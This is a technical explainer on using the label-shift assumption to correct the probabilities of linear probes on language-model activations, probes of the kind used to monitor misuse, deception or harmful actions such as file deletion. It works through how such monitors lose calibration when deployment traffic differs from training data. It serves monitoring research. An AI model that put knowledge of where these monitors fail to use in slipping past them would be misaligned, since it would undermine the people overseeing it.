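# The label-shift assumption for probes on neural network activations

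## Probes, base rates and prior correction

Under the label-shift assumption, the share of positive cases can differ between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on, for instance falling from one in two to one in a hundred, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Epidemiologists and econometricians have relied on this assumption since the 1970s to study rare diseases and events using samples in which cases are heavily overrepresented, then correct the probabilities with a simple calculation.

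Anyone who runs a probe on a neural network can use the same repair. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes the network's internal values as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Companies already use probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. Requests for help with cyberattacks make up a tiny part of such traffic but usually a far larger part of the training set.

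### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is thousands of numbers long in a large model. Because the model already computes these activations, a probe needs very little extra computation compared with a second language model that reads the same conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports a saving of six orders of magnitude. Its probes are designed to detect conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm, and they use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

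A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant, the intercept. For example, if the activation is (0.5, −1, 2), the weights are (2, 1, 0.5) and the intercept is −0.5, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each token in a conversation has its own activation, and the simplest probe averages the per-token scores into one score for the conversation.

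Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting such a probe, turns the score s into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and the toy example's score of 0.5 gives 62%. The score is the log-odds of the probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the score is ln 4, about 1.39. Training finds the weights and the intercept that make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible.

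The main reason to train a probe on half positives when positives are rare in use is to save effort. The base rate, or prior, is the share of positives in a population. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 100 positives, so most of the labelling effort goes to the 9,900 or so negatives. King and Zeng (2001) worked through the same problem for wars in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Each of their 303,814 observations was a pair of countries in one year, and 1,042 of them (0.34%) were wars. A researcher can keep every war, draw a small random sample of the peaceful observations, and lose little precision. When positives and negatives are equally easy to collect, equal shares are close to the best design in many situations.

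Evaluation sets are now usually balanced too. McKenzie and colleagues cut each of theirs down to half high-stakes and half low-stakes examples, and when they added examples from the same sources to the training data, they also drew half from each class.

### Error rates, precision, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a test set holds 100 positives and 100 negatives, and an operator flags every example that scores above some threshold. This flags 90 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. The true-positive rate is the share of positives that are flagged, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that are flagged, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, here 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

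Now run the same probe on 10,000 conversations of which 100 are positive. If both error rates carry over, the flags fall on 90 positives and on 5% of 9,900 negatives, which is 495. Precision drops to 90 out of 585, about 15%, although the probe has not changed. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula, with R for the true-positive rate (also called recall), FPR for the false-positive rate and r for the base rate:

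precision = R·r / (R·r + FPR·(1 − r))

Precision depends on the proportions of the two classes, but the false positive and false negative rates stay the same if only those proportions change, because each rate is computed within a single class.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. If the positives score 3, 2 and 0 and the negatives score 1 and −1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Doubling every score or adding 10 to each does not change the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. A probe can therefore rank examples very well even when its probabilities are far off.

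A probe can rank cases well and still be hard to use where positives are rare. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of cases were high-stakes, about 30% of that probe's flags would be correct.

A probe is calibrated if, among the examples to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are positive. If it gives 200 conversations a probability of 80%, it is calibrated at that level if 160 of them are positive, and overconfident if only 100 are. Calibration depends on the population, so a probe calibrated on a balanced population will generally not be calibrated on one where 1% of examples are positive. Garg, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that even a calibrated predictor may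 differ substantially from the true probability given everything in the input. For example, a probe that gives 50% to every example in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated on that set but does not distinguish positives from negatives.

"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this literature. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This means the threshold was set so that the system refuses one in a thousand of those conversations. It doesn't tell us whether the probe is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. From here on, "calibrated" refers to probabilities.

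An operator who only wants a threshold can often choose one without probabilities. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, in which false positives on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. An operator needs probabilities to know how many flags are correct, to decide whether a flag justifies the cost of a human review, or to combine the probe's output with other evidence.

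### Prior correction

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, splits the odds that an example is positive into two factors. One is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is among positives than among negatives. The other is the odds before anyone has looked at the score, which come from the base rate π alone:

odds(positive | score) = likelihood ratio(score) × π / (1 − π)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write it once for training and once for deployment:

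training log-odds = log likelihood ratio + log-odds of the training base rate

deployment log-odds = log likelihood ratio + log-odds of the deployment base rate

If the likelihood ratio is the same on both lines, subtracting one from the other removes it:

deployment log-odds = training log-odds + log-odds of the deployment base rate − log-odds of the training base rate

This is prior correction. Nobody has to retrain the probe or work out the likelihood ratio. The correction adds one constant to every score.

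A balanced probe has a training base rate of 50%, and so training log-odds of zero. The correction constant is therefore the log-odds of the deployment base rate. For a deployment base rate of 1%, this is ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.595. A raw output of 95% has log-odds of 2.944. Adding the constant gives −1.651, which is a probability of about 16%.

| Probability from the balanced probe | Log-odds | After adding −4.595 | Corrected probability |
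|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −4.595 | 1% |
| 80% | 1.386 | −3.209 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 2.944 | −1.651 | 16% |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 6.907 | 2.312 | 91% |

The probability drops from 95% to 16% because positives are much rarer in deployment. On a balanced set, 95% means that a score at this level comes from a positive 19 times as often as from a negative. Deployment has 99 negatives for every positive, so the odds become 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 16%. The correction doesn't change the order of the examples, so the AUROC stays the same. To flag examples that are more likely positive than negative, an operator has to raise the threshold on the raw output from 50% to 99%.

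The term "prior correction" comes from King and Zeng, who adjust the regression's intercept and leave its weights unchanged. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that, in large samples, randomly dropping negatives from the training set biases the intercept but not the weights. Both results assume that the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. When they are not, King and Zeng note, it can be safer to weight the training examples to restore the population's proportions. The derivation from Bayes' rule makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the score, and requires the probabilities to be correct on the training mix, however the probe computes them.

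*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its share in the new data to its share in the training data, then rescales the results to sum to one. The paper tests this on simulated data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples from each of two classes. On test sets where one class made up 10% of the examples, correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On balanced test sets, where there was nothing to correct, accuracy stayed at 87.0%. These results are encouraging about the arithmetic but give little evidence about probes in deployment, because the training and test examples of each class came from the same simulated distribution.

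### The argument for trusting a corrected probability

The case for using the corrected number rests on three premises.

1. The probe is calibrated on its training mix.
2. Whoever applies the correction knows the deployment base rate.
3. The class-conditional distributions (how examples are distributed among positives alone, and among negatives alone) are the same in deployment as in training.

Therefore the corrected probability is calibrated in deployment.

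The argument is valid. Premise 1 implies that subtracting the log-odds of the training base rate from the probe's output gives the true log likelihood ratio of that output. Premise 3 implies that this ratio is the same in deployment, and premise 2 gives the deployment base rate, whose log-odds are then added. Whether the premises hold for a real probe is a separate question.

Premise 1 often fails at first. The training mix means fresh examples from the same source as the training set, and a probe can do much worse on those than on the examples it was trained on. With thousands of numbers per activation and perhaps a few thousand examples, a linear probe may separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite best answer, because larger weights always fit better, and the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. Prior correction carries this error into the corrected probabilities.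 Suppose that of the examples to which a balanced probe gives 99%, only 90% are positive. At a base rate of 1%, the corrected output is 50%, while the true figure is about 8%. When McKenzie and colleagues sent uncertain cases to a larger model, they measured uncertainty by distance from the median score rather than from 50%, because the probe was too poorly calibrated.

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) recommend calibrating the classifier on held-out data from the training source before correcting for the base rate. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides all the scores by one fitted number. In their experiments, it often left the average prediction too high or too low for some classes. Also adding a fitted constant for each class removes most of that bias. With two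 classes, this amounts to Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the scores.

One test by Alexandari and colleagues used photographs of retinas and shifted the share of healthy eyes from 73% in the original data to 50%. With 1,500 examples, correcting the raw outputs raised accuracy by a median of 2.2 percentage points. The gain was 2.7 points after temperature scaling and 4.6 with the added constants. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the gain under the strongest shift rose from about 14 points to about 24. They also had to estimate the new class shares from the same outputs, so these figures combine the harm poor calibration does to the estimate and to the correction. Either way, someone with a few hundred spare labelled examples from the training source can come much closer to satisfying premise 1.

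Premise 2 is harder to satisfy for probes than for wars. King and Zeng could count wars from the historical record, but nobody has a list of every deceptive answer a model has given. The corrected probability is sensitive to the assumed base rate. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the operator assumes 1%, the correction turns an output of 99% into 50% when it should be 9%. Still, a wrong base rate shifts every log-odds value by the same amount, so one good estimate corrects them all. Operators can estimate the base rate from unlabelled deployment data, but the standard methods assume premise 3.

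Premise 3 is the label-shift assumption. It comes in stronger and weaker forms, depending on whether inputs, activations or only scores have to stay the same. Saerens and colleagues call it a natural requirement and say it means that whoever collects the data must choose training examples only by their label. King and Zeng describe how easily this goes wrong. A researcher takes all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital as positives and a random selection of Americans without liver cancer as negatives. Besides having the disease, the patients have sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests. A classifier trained on these people learns those differences too, and adjusting for the rarity of liver cancer won't remove them.

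The failure is also easy to mistake for a base-rate problem. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. With a threshold carried over from balanced data, one probe classified 99.28% of examples as ready at deployment, where base rates were between 13% and 29%. Eight labelled videos were enough to close most of the accuracy gap, and the paper attributes that gain entirely to the base rate. But since at least 71% of the examples were negatives, the probe must have flagged about 99% of them, and a change in the base rate alone cannot change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. The negatives must therefore have scored differently in deployment than in training, unless the probe had also flagged nearly every negative in the balanced data, which would have made its accuracy there little better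 than chance.

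## What the assumption requires

The objection to the base-rate explanation of the video probe relied on one consequence of label shift: at a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate does not depend on the base rate. An exact definition shows where this comes from. Let x be a text and y its label, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Write p for probabilities in the training population and q for probabilities in deployment. Label shift holds if, for every text x,

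q(x | y = 1) = p(x | y = 1)

q(x | y = 0) = p(x | y = 0)

Here p(x | y = 1) is the probability of drawing the text x from the training positives, and the other terms are defined the same way. The base rate in deployment, q(y = 1), can take any value.

The assumption must hold for each class separately, and it can fail for only one of them. With a probe for cyberattack requests, the attackers in deployment might be the same kinds as in training while the harmless users are very different, for instance because the training negatives came from general chat and the product is a coding assistant.

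Both conditions hold by construction if the training set is a random sample of the population from which examples of the majority class, here the negatives, have been removed at random. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) describes this procedure as a way to make training easier. The remaining negatives are a random sample of all the negatives, so their distribution hasn't changed, and the base rate comes from the original sample. If the longest negatives had been removed instead, the condition for negatives would fail.

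### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but each text's probability of being positive stays the same, so q(y = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x). Under concept shift, the relation between texts and labels changes, though definitions of the term vary. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) uses "proper concept shift" for the case where the mix of texts and the base rate both stay the same and only the pairing of texts with labels changes. This narrow sense is more useful here. If any change in q(y = 1 | x) counted as concept shift, label shift would usually count too, because an ambiguous text is less likely to be positive when positives are rarer.

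*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. In an epidemic, the share of pneumonia patients who cough may stay the same, but a coughing patient is now much more likely to have pneumonia. A classifier based on the covariate-shift assumption would keep giving the old probability.

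A crude probe that detects only whether a request contains the word "exploit" gives a numerical example of the differences. In this example, half of the training requests are harmful, and the word occurs in 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Base rate | Harmful requests with the word | Harmless requests with the word | Share harmful, with the word | Share harmful, without it |
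|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Label shift | 1% | 80% | 20% | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Covariate shift | 32% | 51% | 6% | 80% | 20% |
| Proper concept shift | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In both the label-shift and covariate-shift rows, 20.6% of requests contain the word, so the traffic looks identical to someone who has no labels. An operator who assumes label shift will infer a base rate of 1%, and one who assumes covariate shift will infer 32%. More unlabelled traffic won't settle which is right. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, makes the general point that data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift without labels from deployment.

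Label shift and covariate shift also differ in how the training population must be reweighted to match deployment. In general, each pair of a text x and a label y needs the weight q(x, y) / p(x, y). *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2023) shows that this reduces to q(y) / p(y) under label shift and to q(x) / p(x) under covariate shift. For a balanced training set and a deployment base rate of 1%, label shift gives every positive a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, whether it is a blunt request for ransomware or a carefully disguised one, and every negative a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98.

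### From texts to scores

The label-shift assumption has four forms, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Fixed texts:** within each class, the texts have the same distribution in deployment as in training.
2. **Fixed activations:** within each class, the activations do.
3. **Fixed scores:** within each class, the scores do.
4. **Fixed likelihood ratio:** at every score, the ratio of its probability among positives to its probability among negatives is the same as in training.

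Fixed texts imply fixed activations because the network computes the activations from the text. Garg and colleagues give a short proof that covers any quantity z computed from x, even if the computation involves chance. To find how probable z is within a class, add up over all the texts that could produce it:

q(z | y) = Σₓ p(z | x) · q(x | y) = Σₓ p(z | x) · p(x | y) = p(z | y)

The middle step uses label shift. The first step assumes that a given text produces z with the same probability in deployment as in training. For a probe, this requires the same network, layer and method of choosing or averaging tokens. The text must also be the network's entire input, including any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). If a company fine-tunes the model after training the probe, the activations can change even when users write the same requests.

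The same proof shows that if the distribution of activations within each class stays fixed, so does the distribution of probe scores within each class. The ratio between the two classes' score distributions therefore stays fixed too.

None of these implications can be reversed. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the probe reads the last token of the user's request, everything after that token can change completely, which changes the distribution of texts but not the distribution of activations.

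Activations can also change without changing the scores. With the toy probe's weights of (2, 1, 0.5), adding (1, −2, 0) to any activation changes its score by 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along one direction, and an activation has thousands of dimensions. So a difference between deployment and training activations isn't enough to show that prior correction will fail.

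The likelihood ratio at each score can stay the same even when the score distributions change. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with variance 1, centred at 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. Suppose also that deployment has fewer borderline cases, with half of the examples in each class that would score between 0 and 2 missing. That range contains about 48% of each class, so each class loses about 24%. At any given score, both curves change by the same factor, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. But the share of negatives that score above 2, for example, rises from 2.3% to 3.0%.

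Prior correction requires only that the likelihood ratio stay fixed, because that ratio is all that the derivation from Bayes' rule cancels. Tasche named this condition "invariant density ratio" in 2017 and treated label shift as a special case. Another way to relax the assumption is to require label shift only within strata such as topic or length.

Covariate shift in the texts does not guarantee covariate shift in the scores. Tasche explains that covariate shift is guaranteed to hold after a transformation of the input, whatever the deployment mix, only if the transformation keeps all the information about the label, which a probe's score rarely does. Suppose a probe gives a 50% probability of harm to some chemistry questions, 20% of which are harmful, and to an equal number of security questions, 80% of which are harmful. The probe is calibrated on that mix. If all the deployment traffic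 is about chemistry, only 20% of the requests that score 50% are harmful, even though each individual request is as likely to be harmful as before. So the probe's probabilities may need to be recalibrated even when covariate shift holds for the texts.

### Error rates at every threshold

The true-positive and false-positive rates each depend on the scores of only one class, so if the distribution of scores within each class is the same in deployment as in training, both rates are also the same at every threshold. Lipton and colleagues prove this as a lemma for any fixed classifier. The classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if the inputs within a class have the same distribution, the outputs do too.

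Conversely, the two error rates at every threshold determine both score distributions. For example, the share of negatives that score between 1 and 1.1 is the false-positive rate at 1 minus the false-positive rate at 1.1. Matching error rates at a single threshold are much weaker evidence that the distributions match, because the distributions may differ everywhere else.

If either rate really changes, then the scores can't be fixed, and neither can the activations or the texts. The likelihood ratio can still be fixed, as the example with the missing borderline cases shows, but only because the missing range holds the same share of both classes. If deployment instead lacked half of the examples scoring between 1 and 3, it would lose a far larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and the likelihood ratio would change.

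Precision is a poor test of the assumption because it can drop sharply when only the base rate changes. Accuracy has the same problem because it weights performance on each class by the size of that class.

AUROC is more informative because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the distribution of probe scores within each class stays fixed, AUROC stays fixed too. A change in AUROC therefore refutes the assumption, but an unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm it, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

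### Two examples with normal scores

Take the same normal distributions, with negatives centred at 0 and positives at 2, and a balanced training set. The height of a normal curve with mean m and variance 1 is proportional to e^(−(s − m)²/2), so the log likelihood ratio at score s is

−(s − 2)²/2 + s²/2 = 2s − 2

Because the training set is balanced, 2s − 2 is also the log-odds of a calibrated probe, where s is the raw score before calibration. The AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.645 on s gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 64%.

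**In example (a), both means rise by 0.5.** This could happen if the deployed system prompt, which the training data lacked, added 0.5 to every score. The gap between the classes is the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.92, but at the old threshold the false-positive rate rises to 12.6% and the true-positive rate to 80%. The true log likelihood ratio is now 2s − 3, so the prior-corrected log-odds are always 1 too high. At a score of 3 and a base rate of 1%, prior correction gives log-odds of 4 − 4.595 = −0.595, or a probability of 36%, while the true probability is 17%.

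In **example (b)**, the means move to 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the two classes harder to tell apart. This could happen if the training examples were more clear-cut than real ones. The log likelihood ratio becomes s − 1, half its value on the training data. At a score of 3 and a base rate of 1%, the corrected probability is again 36%, but the true log-odds are 2 − 4.595 = −2.595, a probability of 7%.

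| | Training | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of negatives and positives | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| False-positive rate at 1.645 | 5% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| True-positive rate at 1.645 | 64% | 80% | 44% |
| Log likelihood ratio | 2s − 2 | 2s − 3 | s − 1 |
| True probability at score 3, base rate 1% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

Adding a constant to the log-odds cannot fix example (b). The probe's log-odds are too high by 2 at a score of 3, correct at a score of 1, and too low by 2 at a score of −1, where the corrected probability is 0.02% and the true one is 0.14%. Lowering all the log-odds to fix the high scores would make the errors at low scores worse. The log likelihood ratio has to be halved before the base-rate term is added, which means fitting a new slope.

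The false-positive rate rises by the same amount in both examples, so an operator who checked only harmless traffic couldn't tell which had happened. The true-positive rate distinguishes them, but measuring it requires positives from deployment, which are hard to find.

A constant may not be enough even when the AUROC holds up. Suppose every deployment score is double what it would have been in training, so that the means are 0 and 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.92, but the log likelihood ratio is now s − 2. At a score of 3 and a base rate of 1%, the true probability is 2.7%, but the corrected probability is 36%.

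### Factorizable joint shift

Example (a) belongs to a wider family of shifts in which adding a constant works, but the base rates alone don't give the right constant. Under label shift, the weight that turns the training population into the deployment population depends only on the label. Under covariate shift, it depends only on the text. Factorizable joint shift allows a product of the two:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

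Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, shows that any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or to the two in the opposite order.

A keyword filter can produce one. Return to the requests with the word "exploit", and take 10,000 requests at a base rate of 1% under label shift. The word appears in 80 of the 100 harmful requests and in 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Now put a filter in front of the probe that blocks three out of four requests containing the word, whether or not they are harmful. What reaches the probe is this:

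| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 20 | 495 | 3.9% |
| Without the word | 20 | 7,920 | 0.25% |
| Total | 40 | 8,415 | 0.47% |

The filter lowered the base rate from 1% to 0.47%, because harmful requests contain the word more often than harmless ones. But it didn't change the probability that a request with the word is harmful. An operator who measures the new base rate perfectly and applies prior correction multiplies the training odds of 4 to 1 by 40/8,415 and gets a probability of 1.9%, about half the true figure.

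Tasche derived the general formula in 2022. For two classes, it adds one term to prior correction:

deployment log-odds = prior-corrected log-odds + ln ϱ

The factor ϱ (rho) is the average of u(x) over the training negatives divided by its average over the training positives. In the filter example, u is 0.25 for texts with the word and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.85 for negatives and 0.40 for positives, so ϱ is 2.125, and multiplying the odds by ϱ brings the 1.9% back to 3.9%. Under label shift, ϱ is 1, so ln ϱ is 0. Under covariate shift, ln ϱ exactly cancels the base-rate terms, and no correction is needed. In example (a), ln ϱ is −1. Tasche suggests "scaled density ratios" as a better name for this kind of shift, since the likelihood ratio changes only by a constant factor.

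Unlabelled traffic alone isn't enough to find ϱ. If the operator knows the deployment base rate from another source, they can solve for ϱ by choosing the constant so that the corrected probabilities average to that base rate. In the filter example, ordinary prior correction gives an average of 0.23% where the base rate is 0.47%, so the operator can see the mismatch. If the base rate is unknown, the problem has no unique answer. With two classes, any assumed base rate has a ϱ that reproduces the unlabelled traffic exactly.

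One could find a constant that makes the average come out right even in example (b), where no constant is right at every score, so matching the average doesn't show that the shift is factorizable. Example (b) does fit an even broader type of shift that Tasche discusses, in which the deployment probability only has to be an increasing function of the training probability. The ranking is then still useful, but getting the deployment probabilities requires learning that function.

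### Which way the causation runs

Unlabelled data cannot be used to distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so it would help to have some other reason to expect one or the other. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) base such a reason on the direction of causation. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less common, there is no reason to think the mechanism has changed too.

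Their example of predicting a cause from an effect is reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the label causes the input. If people start writing more 7s, for instance because of a new postcode, they will presumably form them in the same way as before. This is label shift, because p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed. Their example of predicting an effect from a cause is predicting how cells cut and rejoin the RNA copies of genes from the genetic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the machinery that acts on them may well be the same. In that case p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays fixed, which is covariate shift.

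The argument gives a default expectation, which can fail if something else influences both the cause and the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the frequency of causes and the mechanism can both change when two datasets come from different values of a common cause. A product can be such a common cause. A tool for security professionals may attract more attackers than a general chatbot, and it also changes how all its users write, including attackers. The base rate and the distributions within each class then both change.

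Sampling training examples at random within each class of the deployment population also produces label shift, whichever way the causation runs. Prior correction therefore works for King and Zeng's design, even though the wars they predict are plausibly effects of their political and economic predictors, which would otherwise suggest covariate shift. The causal argument matters when the training data come from somewhere else, and whether it supports label shift then depends on what the label means.

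For a probe that detects harmful requests, the label may record what the user wants. The user's intention then produces the words, and label shift is a reasonable default, because twice as many attackers should send twice as many requests of the same kinds. But the label may instead record an annotator's judgement of the text under a written policy. In that case the text produces the label, and the same text should get the same label wherever it appears, which is the covariate-shift assumption.

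If the policy determines the label of every text, each text is harmful with probability 0 or 1, and covariate shift and label shift can both hold for texts. For scores that don't separate the classes perfectly, the two assumptions can't both hold once the base rate changes. Whether prior correction works then depends on whether the mix of texts within each class has changed, which the policy doesn't determine.

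A text can also contain both causes and effects of its label, which *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats formally. For example, a frustrating exchange may lead a user to want something harmful, and the user's request then expresses that wish. If frustrating exchanges become rarer, a larger share of harmful requests will follow other kinds of opening, so the label-shift assumption fails for the conversation as a whole.

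Suppose a researcher asks a person or a model to write 500 false answers and 500 true ones. The request determines the label, and the label shapes the text, so the causal direction favours label shift. The assumption should hold between two batches written to the same kind of request, because asking for 10 lies instead of 500 doesn't change what a requested lie looks like. A lie that a model tells in deployment without being asked may also start from something like a decision to deceive, but a different process produces the text, and the argument requires the same mechanism as well as the same direction of causation.

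Suppose a probe reads a model's activations on a conversation to predict a future action, such as whether the model will delete a user's files. The conversation influences the action, so the input produces the label. If the model, its tools and its settings stay the same, a given context leads to deletion with the same probability in training and deployment. This is good reason to expect covariate shift at the level of texts. If deletions are rarer in deployment, the likely explanation is that the contexts are different. This causal relationship gives no reason to expect that the contexts that do lead to deletion will resemble those in the training set.

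The causal direction can also differ between training and deployment for the same label. To build a balanced training set for the file-deletion probe, someone might decide on 500 transcripts that end in a deletion and 500 that don't, then write a conversation leading up to each ending. In that dataset, the text follows from the label, but in deployment the conversation comes first. The same thing happens with harmful requests when a writer produces training texts to fit a label, while in deployment an annotator labels texts that users have written. The causal argument then supports neither label shift nor covariate shift. In training, p(x | y) depends on what the writer thinks leads to a deletion, while in deployment it depends on which contexts users create and how the model reacts to them.

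## Stratified balancing and matched pairs

Balancing the training set can break the label-shift assumption, even when every training text comes from real traffic. But randomly dropping harmless requests from a sample of a company's traffic leaves both class-conditional distributions unchanged.

But if most harmful requests are about computer security and most harmless ones are not, a probe can score well just by detecting the topic. To prevent this, the company might use stratified balancing, which means choosing examples so that both classes have the same mix of topics. The same method works for length or for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative, like "Paris is in France", or negated, like "Paris is not in Spain").

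### Each class as a mixture of strata

Let z be the stratum of a text, such as its topic. The distribution of texts within a class is an average over the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of that class:

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | y) · p(x | y, z) in training

q(x | y) = Σ_z q(z | y) · q(x | y, z) in deployment

If the company picks at random within each group defined by y and z, such as harmful security requests, then p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z), and only the groups' shares can differ. Stratified balancing makes p(z | y = 1) equal to p(z | y = 0). If q(z | y = 1) and q(z | y = 0) differ in deployment, the balanced mix can match at most one of them, so label shift must fail for at least one class.

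The first of two exceptions is when both classes already had the same topic mix. If 30% of harmful and 30% of harmless requests are about security, a balanced set with 30% in each class changes nothing. A set with 50% in each class changes both distributions, but the likelihood ratio of each text stays the same because the share of security requests changes by the same factor in both classes. The likelihood ratio of the score may still change, because texts on several topics can have the same score.

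The second exception is that the score does not depend on the stratum once the label is given, so p(s | y, z) = p(s | y). Then the shares no longer matter:

q(s | y) = Σ_z q(z | y) · p(s | y) = p(s | y)

The texts and activations have changed, but the score distributions haven't, so prior correction still works. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for the case where the base rate stays the same and only the correlation between stratum and label changes.

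### An example with two topics

Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful. Topic A accounts for 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. At the chosen threshold, the probe's true-positive rate is 90% on topic A and 60% elsewhere, and its false-positive rate is 10% on topic A and 1% elsewhere.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Base rate | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
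|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% | 720 | 990 | 42% |
| Elsewhere | 200 | 89,100 | 0.22% | 120 | 891 | 12% |
| All traffic | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 840 | 1,881 | 31% |

Suppose the company evaluates the same probe on a set where topic A makes up half of each class. The true-positive rate is 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%, and the false-positive rate is 5.5%. Prior correction to a base rate of 1% predicts that 12% of flags will be correct, but 31% are. (The true figure outside topic A is also 12%, by coincidence.) The company would expect 6,195 flags and get 2,721.

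The prediction is too low mainly because half of the harmless requests in the balanced set are on topic A, compared with a tenth in deployment, and false positives are ten times as common on that topic. If the company had instead dropped harmless requests at random, it would have measured rates of 84% and 1.9% and correctly predicted 31%, although that figure still doesn't show the difference between topics.

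The estimate can also be too high. Suppose topic A is computer security and most users are security professionals, so that 80% of harmless requests and only 10% of harmful ones are on topic A. With the same error rates within each topic, 7% of flags are correct. The balanced set is identical in both cases and gives the same 12% estimate, so it gives no information about the size or direction of the error.

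### One base rate per stratum

In this example, the distributions within each topic are the same in training and deployment, but each topic's base rate falls by a different amount, from 50% to 7.5% on topic A and to 0.22% elsewhere. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, call this conditional probability shift:

q(x | y, z) = p(x | y, z), but q(y | z) ≠ p(y | z)

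They show that Bayes' rule then gives prior correction with a separate constant for each stratum. With two classes, it reads:

deployment log-odds = training log-odds + log-odds of the stratum's deployment base rate − log-odds of the stratum's training base rate

For a balanced probe, the last term is zero. The constant is −2.52 on topic A and −6.10 elsewhere, compared with −4.60 for ordinary prior correction. If the probe assigns a request a 99% probability, the corrected probability is 89% on topic A and 18% elsewhere, while ordinary prior correction gives 50% for both. The formula requires the training probability to be correct within each stratum, so calibration on the training set as a whole is not enough.

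This correction can matter even when the overall base rate stays the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk give the example of a disease that affects 40% of older people and 20% of younger people in the training data, and 50% and 10% in the new data. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30% both times. Ordinary prior correction would then do nothing, although every probability needs to change. Conversely, if topic A becomes more common and the base rate within each topic stays the same, probabilities that already take the topic into account need no correction.

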